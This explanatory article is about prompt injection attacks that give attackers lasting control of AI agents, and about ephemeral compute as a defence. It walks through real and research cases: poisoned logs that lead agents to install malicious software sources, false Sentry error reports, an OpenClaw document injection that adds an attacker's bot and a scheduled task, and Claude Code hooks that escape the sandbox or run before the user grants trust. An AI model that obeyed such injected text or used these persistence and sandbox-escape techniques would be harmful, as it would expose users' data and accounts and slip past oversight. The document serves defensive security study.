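# Persistent Compromise of AI Agents through Prompt Injection, and Ephemeral Compute as a Defence

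## What prompt injection is and what makes a compromise last

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker places instructions in material the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The term dates from 2022. Since then, companies have connected models to tools such as a command shell, a browser or an email account. Engineers call a model an agent when a program runs it in a loop with such tools. An injected instruction can lead an agent to send private files to a stranger or change the settings of the computer it works on.

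Some of these effects end with the task, but others remain, such as an altered setting, a false note in the agent's memory or a stolen password. A persistent compromise is attacker influence that outlasts the run in which it entered. One defence is to give the agent a fresh machine for each task and destroy that machine afterwards. How much influence this removes depends on where the influence is stored.

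### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds before the model returns its final answer.

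A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. It mixes the vendor's instructions and the user's request with the contents of whatever file or web page the last command fetched. Codex also sends the conversation so far with every query, because its designers chose to keep requests stateless, meaning that the server doesn't have to remember earlier ones. A poisoned page that enters the context at the third step is therefore still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space.

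A session is one run of an agent, and the harness discards the conversation history when it ends. The model's parameters do not change in use, so the poisoned page can affect a later session only if it leaves something in persistent state. Persistent state is anything that survives a session and can affect a later one, such as files, memory, configuration or caches.

### Why the boundary between instructions and data is unreliable

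Developers try to tell the model which text to obey. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents commonly add a label for tool output to mark outside content that the model should use as information but never obey.

Labels and content reach the model in one stream. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this weakness to that of the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could command the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

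Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database in a form that the database cannot interpret as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no equivalent defence, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and he advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

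*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports this view with experiments. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then put real user messages under the tool label. Across four models, the classifier still rated these messages 76–88% likely to be user text, and never more than 20% likely to be tool output. Its ratings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate was 2% where the injected command was rated least likely to be user text and 70% where it was rated most likely. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye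 and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

Training has nevertheless brought the success rates down, at least for some models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, given in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, are lower still. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a later Gray Swan comparison in which the probability of compromise across 15 attacks varied widely, from 2.3% for Google's Gemini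 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

These rates apply only to the attacks the testers tried. Ye and colleagues argue that models score well on benchmarks largely because they have learned to recognise known attack patterns. They cite work in which human attackers who adapted their wording succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Even a 3.77% success rate is about one success in 27 attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can easily plant text in many places.

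### Two independent distinctions

In a direct injection, the attacker's instructions reach the agent through the user's message. In an indirect injection, they are in content that the agent reads while it works. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and showed that an attacker needs access only to something the victim's system will retrieve, not to the system itself.

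How an injection enters and how long its influence lasts are separate matters, although common usage blurs them. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, for instance, describes prompt injection as a threat confined to the active session and contrasts it with memory poisoning, in which the attacker plants false entries in an assistant's memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the path of entry and the duration as independent, which gives four combinations.

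*Direct and session-bound.* Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a phishing test that a researcher at the company ran on its staff in February 2026. The phishing email persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was the victim, so "direct" refers to the injection's route through the user's prompt, not to the user's intent.

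An indirect injection can be limited to one session. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview. The model may obey, but the line will not affect the next run unless someone submits the CV again.

A direct injection can have a lasting effect when a user's message leads an agent to save a false statement in its memory or files, and a later session relies on it. Xie and colleagues built a benchmark on this pattern, in which the second session begins with an innocent request. The danger is clearest when several people share one agent, because one person can plant a false statement that harms another.

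An indirect prompt injection can cause a lasting compromise. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a planted file named AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. The harness loads AGENTS.md files as standing instructions for the model, and a website can save one to the Downloads folder without a click. When the firm's researchers opened Codex in that folder, which Codex trusts once the user has worked there, and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed a malicious package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the attempts used a harmless stand-in for the package. Codex applies these settings to the whole machine, so the attacker's command runs again in each later session, even when the user is working on an unrelated project.

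The figures in the last case come from a company whose own product blocked the attack, but the file on the customer's machine was real, and nobody knew how it had got there. Poisoned memory is less well documented outside the laboratory. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro that researchers still produce most demonstrations and that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly.

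### The four stages of a lasting attack

Xie and colleagues divide a lasting attack into injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. An early demonstration by Greshake and colleagues shows all four in simple form. They gave a chat application built on GPT-4 a small store for notes.

1. **Injection.** The application took in text that contained the attacker's instructions.
2. **Persistence.** Following them, it saved part of that text among its notes. The researchers then reset the application, and it behaved normally again.
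3. **Incorporation.** In the new session the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and the saved text re-entered the context.
4. **Activation.** The application obeyed the text a second time. The payload was harmless and made it talk like a pirate.

The third stage is easy to overlook, because stored text does nothing until it comes back into view. Xie and colleagues express this by writing the context at one step as

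*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

where *I* stands for the system's standing instructions, *H* for the history of the current session, *q* for the current input and *A* for the procedure that puts them together. The remaining term, *p*, is the part of persistent state that the agent system loads at that step. *H* vanishes when the session ends. The full store, which they call *P*, determines what can survive, while *p* determines which of the survivors can influence the model.

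Loading may be unconditional, as when a harness reads an instruction file at every start, or conditional, as when an agent searches its memory only if a question seems to call for it. The attacker does not have to be present when the text is loaded or know what the later user will ask. The stored text does not have to match the original, since an agent may summarise or rephrase what it saves and keep the harmful part.

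Xie and colleagues took the idea from stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. Suppose an online shop publishes customer reviews. A visitor's browser runs any script, or small program, in the shop's pages, and the script can act within the visitor's account at the shop. If the shop doesn't make code in reviews harmless before adding them to its pages, an attacker can post a review that contains a script. The shop's database keeps the review, and when another customer opens the page days later, the browser runs the script as though the shop had written it. In the reflected variant, the script is in a link and runs only when someone opens that link. This variant resembles a session-bound injection.

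The comparison fits the timing of the attack well but its remedy poorly. A web developer can encode each review so that the browser displays any script in it as text instead of running it. This works because browsers process data and instructions differently, and David C argues that models do not. An agent's operator cannot encode a saved note in a way that guarantees the model will read it without obeying it.

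### What can outlive a session

A compromise can last because the machine persists. In the Codex case, the changed settings are on the user's computer and stay in effect until someone finds and reverses them.

State kept outside the machine may also survive. Anthropic warns that each time an agent starts, it reloads any injection stored in product memory, instruction files, mounted workspaces (folders that a separate machine shares with the agent) or the working directories of scheduled agents. If this state is in a separate service or on another computer, a new machine that connects to it also receives the injected text.

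Stolen credentials are the hardest of these to reach, because the attacker holds a copy. The researchers at Forever Security also wrote an instruction file for Claude Code, which led the agent in about half of their tests to redirect its traffic to a server they controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, a digital key that keeps the user signed in. The researchers replayed a captured token and took over the account without running any code on the victim's computer. Cancelling the token would have stopped them, but wiping the computer would not. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, the prompt also didn't need to persist into a second session, because the sender could keep any working credentials that came back.

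Ephemeral compute means machines that a platform creates for one task or session and destroys afterwards. Whatever an attacker changed on the machine's own disk or in its working memory disappears with it.

Immutable infrastructure means machines that operators replace and never modify. To change a setting or install an update, they build a new image, the stored template from which a machine starts, and replace the old machine with one made from it. Every machine made from the same image therefore starts in the same condition.

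The first property concerns how long a machine exists, and the second concerns how changes reach it. A server built from a fixed image may run for months, and an attacker who gets into it can stay until the operator replaces it. A machine that exists for ten minutes may start from a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier machine's disk. If the operator took that snapshot after a poisoned session, the new machine is compromised before its first task begins.

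## How text in logs and documents becomes an action

### From a web request to a shell command

An operations agent maintains a running computer system, investigating faults and often repairing them. Suppose one works for a small social network, on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that has been running for months and keeps its files between tasks. The agent can run shell commands, install software, and read the site's logs, where software records events such as errors and logins. An outsider cannot access this machine but can send requests to the site, as any visitor can.

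*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) is, by its own account, the first security analysis of such agents. Its main demonstration was an attack on SocialNet, a test site whose agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

1. **The request.** The outsider asks the site to follow another user. In the field for that user's name, the outsider enters a sentence which claims that an outdated web server is causing the site's "page not found" errors. The sentence also gives a remedy, which is to add a certain software source and upgrade the server from it.
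2. **The log line.** No user has that name, so the request fails. The site writes an error to its log and includes the name it received, because a programmer who investigates the error will want to see it.
3. **The alert.** The outsider sends many more requests that fail. More than 100 errors in 60 seconds set off an alert, and the alert starts the agent.
4. **The context.** The agent checks the network and memory figures and then fetches the web server's log. The harness adds the log to the context, including the outsider's sentence.
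5. **The false diagnosis.** The model reports that an outdated web server is causing the errors. In fact the outsider's own requests caused them.
6. **The command.** The agent adds the software source and upgrades the server. Whoever controls that source can now run code of their choice on the machine.

The software source remains in the machine's settings after the session ends, so a later upgrade may fetch the attacker's code again.

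The planted sentence gives the agent a quick way to finish its task, not an instruction to abandon it. Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. The agent made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the exact version of the web server, which the outsider had not supplied, and putting it in its report. A human approving the repair would have seen a specific and plausible explanation.

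### Why logs are a special case

Outsiders supply much of the text in a log, although it looks like internal data because the operator's own software writes every line and no outsider can edit the file. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the web address a visitor requests, the text a browser sends to identify itself, the domain names a computer looks up and the usernames people try at a login page. In cloud storage, whoever uploads or requests a file chooses the name that appears in the access log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider should record such names faithfully because investigators need them, so operators can't solve the problem by leaving outsiders' text out of the log.

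The agent also reads logs when its operator expects it to change something. Installing an update during an incident may be part of an operations agent's job, so an install prompted by injected text is harder to recognise than it would be from an agent that summarises web pages. The outsider can even choose the moment, since the errors that carry the text into the log can also raise the alert.

Logs are harder to attack than web pages in one respect. An attacker can write an entire web page, but can influence a log only through certain fields and usually doesn't know which of them the site records. Pasquini and colleagues automated the search for these fields with a program that explored the site, then sent malformed requests with the planted text in every field it could alter. On SocialNet, 120 requests produced 29 poisoned records.

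### What the log experiments found

Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. On average, 90% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking site where the outsider's text could appear only inside web addresses, whose encoding garbled it. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, but they still succeeded 82.2% of the time when GPT-4.1 used the more careful of the two agent designs.

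A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair, so the 90% is not a rate of completed break-ins. The researchers also rebuilt the virtual machines before every trial, so the figure does not show how long an attack would have lasted without a rebuild.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. When the false diagnosis was replaced with ten standard injections, such as demands to ignore all previous instructions, none worked in three tries each, even in the easiest configuration for the attacker. The agent recognised the text as an attack in just over half of these runs. Two commercial detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2, flagged none of the false diagnoses, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%.

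Both models are now old. The main follow-up, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), tested newer ones. It planted commands in 32 realistic records from Amazon's cloud, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated builds. Ten more records described ordinary faults and contained no attack. Eight models, acting as debugging assistants with permission to run commands, read each record five times. The test harness intercepted their commands, so none ran. The table shows the results as percentages of trials.

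| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 |

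Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in 19.4% of the trials it issued a different one that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no such commands after harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to issue a dangerous command without an attack as with one, so its dangerous commands are not evidence that the planted text influenced it. Llama tends to act on whatever a log recommends, which is a hazard even without an attacker. These comparisons are rough, because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not check how accurate the patterns were.

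Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one planted command but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system if the harness had not intercepted it. In all five trials, GPT-4o refused a crude command marked as a system override but accepted one that cited an invented company procedure. Filters from Google and Microsoft and an open-source filter caught at most one of the 32 attacks, although they caught the same text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log.

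A plain instruction helped most models. When Shah told them to investigate and report without making any repairs, seven of the eight issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

Removing an agent's ability to act doesn't protect the people who rely on its reports. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, summarise artificial security logs of attacks such as SQL injection, without access to any tools. They placed the injected text in the same requests that carried the attacks. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict that the event was harmless, spoiled 96% of the summaries. Most of these summaries left out the attack or played it down rather than calling it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for false verdicts would have missed them. The strongest defence in the study, which limited the model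 to a few fixed answers, still let 38% of the prompt injections through.

Logs allow one remedy that documents don't. The site's own software determines a log's format, so an operator can find out in advance which fields outsiders fill. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that does this. During setup, it sends the site requests containing a unique marker and records every place the marker appears in the logs. When the agent later asks for a log, the filter replaces the text in those places with a neutral label such as "User#12", so the model never sees the outsider's words.

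None of the original attacks worked against the filter. In a separate test on ordinary faults, the agent solved 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 without it, so losing the filtered text made little difference. The protection depends on the setup having found every such field, and it doesn't cover text that arrives some other way.

Another approach restricts the last step of the attack. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) proposes a design in which the model can only recommend a type of repair, and ordinary software translates the recommendation into a command from an approved list. Such an agent couldn't add an unknown software source unless the list allowed it. It could still apply an approved repair to the wrong machine, which in a factory may endanger people.

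### Documents, web pages and tool results

Most other text that agents read has no fixed format, and agents often read it specifically for the parts that strangers wrote. An agent can't answer questions about a web page, an email, a shared file or the README file that introduces a software project if a filter hides it. Anthropic warns that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README into the model's context, because the checks cover the connector's code and not the data it fetches. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff discussed the malicious prompt on the messaging service Slack until somebody noticed that some of the company's own agents read Slack. An attack on the open-source agent OpenClaw also started with a document, and one on the coding agent Cline started with the title of a public bug report.

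Tool results lie somewhere between logs and web pages, because they come from a service the user has chosen but may contain anybody's text. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack through tool results that the security company Tenet named Agentjacking. Many websites report their own errors to Sentry, an error-tracking service, using a key in their public pages that lets anyone submit a report. Tenet's researchers used such keys to submit false reports containing a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the command with all of the developer's permissions.

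Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. It reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests against more than 100 organisations, with agents including Claude Code and Cursor. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even when they had instructions to ignore it. Tenet is a security company reporting figures for its own discovery, but Sentry acknowledged the problem. Sentry declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and instead blocked one particular string of text. The attack closely resembles the one on SocialNet, because in both a public interface accepts a stranger's error report and the agent reads it while looking for something to repair.

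### How often current models obey

The success rates in these experiments are far higher than those the leading developers publish. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks. The rate was 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to earlier results. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in another Gray Swan test, where its predecessor Opus 4.8 scored 5.5%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against two other versions of GPT-5.6 than against Sol. TechRepublic gives the rates as 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

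Attacks in some older tests no longer succeed. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, ran GPT-5.4 without added defences on part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent does office, travel and banking tasks while reading poisoned content. The model never carried out the attacker's goal. A short run on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, also produced no successful attacks.

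A low rate for each attempt can still add up. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.1%, this gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Here *n* counts only the poisoned items an agent reads, but an agent that reads more gives attackers more places to put them. In a log, the attacker largely controls *n*. If the 29 poisoned records from SocialNet were independent attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded.

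Real attempts aren't independent, so these results are too high. Gray Swan's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, also reported by The Decoder, show by how much. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.7, the formula predicts 9.5%, and the measured figure was 5–6%. This is probably because attacks fail with almost every wording in some situations and succeed within a few attempts in others. Twenty-nine copies of the same sentence in one log would be even less independent. An attacker can do better by varying the wording or by trying many organisations.

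### What the benchmarks leave out

A model's score on a benchmark depends on the kind of attacks the benchmark uses. In AgentDojo the attacker's goal is usually unrelated to the user's task, and a model can learn to notice the mismatch. A false diagnosis in a log has no such mismatch, which may be why the standard injections failed against GPT-4o on SocialNet while the tailored ones nearly always worked. Shah's results for the two Claude models suggest that today's best models are harder to fool than GPT-4o, and those results date from April 2026, before several newer releases. But a score of zero on AgentDojo doesn't establish that a model would resist a believable error report.

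Results also depend on the scoring. Checking only for the attacker's exact goal would have given Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score in Shah's experiment and missed the other dangerous commands.

AgentDojo also ends before a delayed attack would take effect, and it doesn't require an attack to save anything that a later task will load. Tan and colleagues built a benchmark in which harmless-looking steps save content that a later task loads. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, which had scored zero on the older tests.

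### Attacks in the wild

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mainly found injections on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in the same week of 2026. Google searched a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, focusing on blogs, forums and comment sections. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes Forcepoint's examples, including a page that directed agents to a private administration page and others that tried to send traffic to addresses the attacker chose.

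Criminals have also begun to trade in injection tools. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed forums were advertising them by subscription (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Proofpoint read this as preparation for attacks on AI assistants and agents. A planted page or an advertised tool is good evidence that somebody intends to attack, but it doesn't show how many agents have obeyed. Such cases may be hard to count because, as Anthropic notes, when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data away, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

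## How an attack stays on the agent's machine

An injected instruction has to get past the model only once if it leads the agent to install something that runs by itself. Once the model has written a file or started a program, the operating system or the harness runs the attacker's code. For example, later upgrades use the software source that the agent added on SocialNet, whether or not a model is involved. Switching to a model that never obeys injected text would prevent new infections but would not remove code already in place.

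### Where the code can stay

The table assumes an ordinary computer or a long-running server, whose disk keeps its contents when a session ends. In a rebuild, the operator replaces the machine with one made from an image that predates the attack. The last three columns are based on how operating systems and harnesses normally work, not on a single experiment.

| Kind | What the attacker adds or changes | What runs or uses it again | End of session | Reboot | Rebuild |
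|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background process | A running program | Nothing, because it never stopped | Survives unless the platform stops it | Stops | Removed |
| Scheduled task | An entry in the operating system's scheduler | The clock | Survives | Survives | Removed |
| Shell startup file | A line in a file such as .zshrc | Each new shell | Survives | Survives | Returns if the operator restores the home folder |
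| Altered package or program | A backdoored copy of a tool such as Python | Anyone who uses the tool | Survives | Survives | Returns if the operator restores the folder or cache that holds it |
| Added account | A login on the machine | The attacker, by logging in | Survives | Survives | Removed |
| Added chat integration | An access token and a permitted sender in the agent's configuration | A message from the attacker | Survives | Survives | Returns with the agent's configuration |
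| Harness hook | A command in a settings file | A set event, such as the start of a session | Survives | Survives | Returns with the settings file |
| Tool-server configuration | A start command in a configuration file | The harness, when it opens the project | Survives | Survives | Returns with the configuration file |

The first five kinds are standard malware techniques, while the last three exist because of the harness. Hooks and tool-server configuration are often stored in a project's repository, the shared folder that holds its code and history. Downloading an infected repository to a clean machine therefore brings the malicious hooks and configuration back, and a worm can use this to spread.

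### A background process in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can run Python code and process uploaded files in a container, an isolated environment started for the conversation. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park of the security company Trend Micro describes how an attacker could leave a program running there. A malicious prompt made ChatGPT save a script in the folder for the user's files and run it in the background. The script checked the folder for new documents and changed the links in them. A user who uploaded a harmless Word or Excel file could get back a version whose links led to phishing sites.

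The model took part only in the first step, and the later uploads didn't need to contain any injected text.

The platform resets the container and stops background processes when the user's session ends, so the script could not affect the next session. But sessions can last several hours, and a reset does not restore altered documents that the user has already downloaded or sent to colleagues. Park presents the instruction as a typed prompt. He says a single indirect injection could have the same effect, but gives no success rate. The tests he gives dates for are from 2024, and OpenAI may have restricted the container since then.

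### From a document to a scheduled task

OpenClaw takes requests through chat services and runs continuously on the user's own computer, so no platform resets its environment. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an attack that used this lack of resets to gain lasting control.

In the researchers' scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer, with a model such as GPT-5.2, and connects it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace accounts. The attacker creates a bot on the messaging service Telegram, then prepares a document that begins with ordinary business text and contains an injection further down. When the agent reads the document as part of a task, the injection causes it to add the bot as a new chat integration, using an access token supplied in the injected text. The agent also adds the attacker's account to the list of people whose messages it accepts. The attacker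 then receives a message confirming that the connection works.

The attacker no longer needed prompt injection after this point. OpenClaw treated messages from the bot as user requests, so a filter that scans outside content for instructions would have found nothing. The model could still refuse any request, which makes a chat integration less reliable for the attacker than the other entries in the table. In the demonstration the agent found files on the computer, sent their contents to the attacker's server and deleted the originals.

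The researchers next used the bot to tell the agent to create a scheduled task in Windows. At every interaction, OpenClaw's harness adds to the context a file named SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity and limits. The scheduled task rewrote this file every two minutes, adding an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's server. If a user had restored the file, the task would have overwritten it within two minutes. Removing the Telegram bot would not have helped either, because the task did not depend on it. The user would have had to delete the task before repairing the file.

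In the last step, the agent downloaded and ran Sliver, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Sliver doesn't use the agent, so the attacker could have kept control even if the user had uninstalled OpenClaw.

OpenClaw also has its own scheduler, called the heartbeat. As Terra Security explains, it reads a list of tasks from a file and gives them to the model as if a user had typed them. A cautious model might refuse a suspicious task from that list, but Windows runs scheduled tasks without involving a model.

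Zenity Labs withheld the wording of the injection and gave no success rate. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence is possible using only OpenClaw's intended features, but not how often it would work. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reviewed OpenClaw incidents in February. It classed changes to an agent's configuration as a technique researchers had demonstrated, not one attackers were already using. In one of its cases, which required no prompt injection, a malicious link changed OpenClaw's configuration so that commands no longer needed the user's confirmation. The attacker could then run commands directly on the computer.

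Such changes last because these agents keep their configuration in plain files, do not check the files for tampering, and reload the gateway's configuration at each start (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026).

### Hooks and tool servers

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically when a set event occurs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists events at the start and end of a session, during each turn of the conversation, and before and after each tool call. To prevent the agent from deleting folders, a developer could specify an event (before a tool call), a condition (the call is a shell command that deletes something) and a script in the settings file. When the model requests such a command, the harness first passes the details to the script and cancels the command if the script returns a refusal.

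The model can't influence whether the script runs. Developers value hooks because even a persuasive prompt can't make the harness skip a safety check. An attacker's hook runs just as reliably. If the attacker attaches it to the start of a session, it runs before the user types a request, and it can also add text to the model's context.

The Codex and OpenClaw harnesses also have hooks, and OpenClaw lets add-on packages called skills register them. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) describes an OpenClaw hook that lets a skill add its own guidance files to the agent's starting context. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes a malicious skill makes to the agent's configuration can remain after the skill is uninstalled.

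Tool servers give an attacker a similar opening. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A local MCP server is a program on the user's computer, and a configuration file contains the command that starts it. The harness runs this command to make the tool available, even if the model never uses the tool. An attacker who can edit the file can therefore replace the command with one that starts a different program.

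Both mechanisms can also bypass a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it confines the model's shell commands, but hooks and local MCP servers still run outside it. A confined command could therefore escape by writing a hook that the harness later runs.

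GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes a flaw in how the sandbox protected one settings file. If the file did not exist when Claude Code started, malicious code inside the sandbox could create it and add a hook, which ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions at the next start. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. A broader remedy is to run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic notes also confines hooks and MCP servers.

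### Code that runs before the user agrees

When a user opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file that defines a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking the question, so the attacker's hook ran automatically. The other two cases were similar. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user had accepted before reading and running the project's configuration. It advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

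Researchers at the security company Check Point also reported three flaws in this period. Their account of hooks, in *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), differs slightly from Anthropic's. Their test hook opened Calculator only after they had accepted the trust question, but the question hadn't mentioned that hooks would run. Anthropic does not name the people who sent it the three reports, so the two accounts may concern different discoveries.

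Check Point's other two attacks took effect before the user answered the trust question. In one, the project's settings approved the project's own MCP servers in advance, and the start command ran while the question was still on the screen. In the other, a setting redirected Claude Code's traffic to a server the attacker chose. Claude Code sent its first requests before the user answered, and each contained the user's full API key, the credential that identifies a paying account. Anthropic fixed the hook flaw about five weeks after the report, the MCP flaw in under three weeks and the redirection in two months.

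Similar flaws have appeared elsewhere in the product. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes one in which a program named in a project's version-control settings ran before the trust question appeared. GitHub Advisory Database (2026) lists another, published in March, that let a repository put the user in a permissive mode without the question appearing. Li and colleagues consider Check Point's findings defects that a developer can repair in its own harness, but they expect the exposure to recur because current harnesses all keep their configuration in ordinary files.

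Even a trust question that works correctly leaves the user with a hard decision. Codex now requires a second approval for each hook and won't run a changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that this approval covers the hook's definition but not the contents of any script the hook refers to. Datadog also found that an attacker could avoid hooks by putting an MCP server in a project's configuration, because Codex started the server as soon as the user trusted the project.

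The attack on Claude Code changed the project setting that determines where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git, a version-control program, while it starts, and the changed setting made it run a fake copy from the repository. The fake copy then called the real Git so that everything appeared normal. Neither attack needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command, but both needed the user to trust the project.

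Datadog recommends treating that decision like running the project's setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The company is developing a product against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But it also cites an attack outside the laboratory, in which three malicious packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript software, installed hooks in Claude Code that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. That is stronger evidence of real use than MITRE had in February.

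### Restricting what the agent can write

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists controls that the company's security testers consider mandatory, including limits on network access and two rules about writing files.

One rule is to block all writing outside the workspace, the folder that holds the current project. This stops an agent from changing shell startup files or placing a backdoored copy of Python in the user's program folder. It also protects the settings of tools such as Git, where a changed address could send private data to the attacker. The rule should prevent new system accounts and software sources too, since adding them normally requires changes outside the workspace. It may not stop scheduled tasks, because a program can request one from the operating system's scheduler, which then writes the entry. The sandbox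 therefore has to block the request as well.

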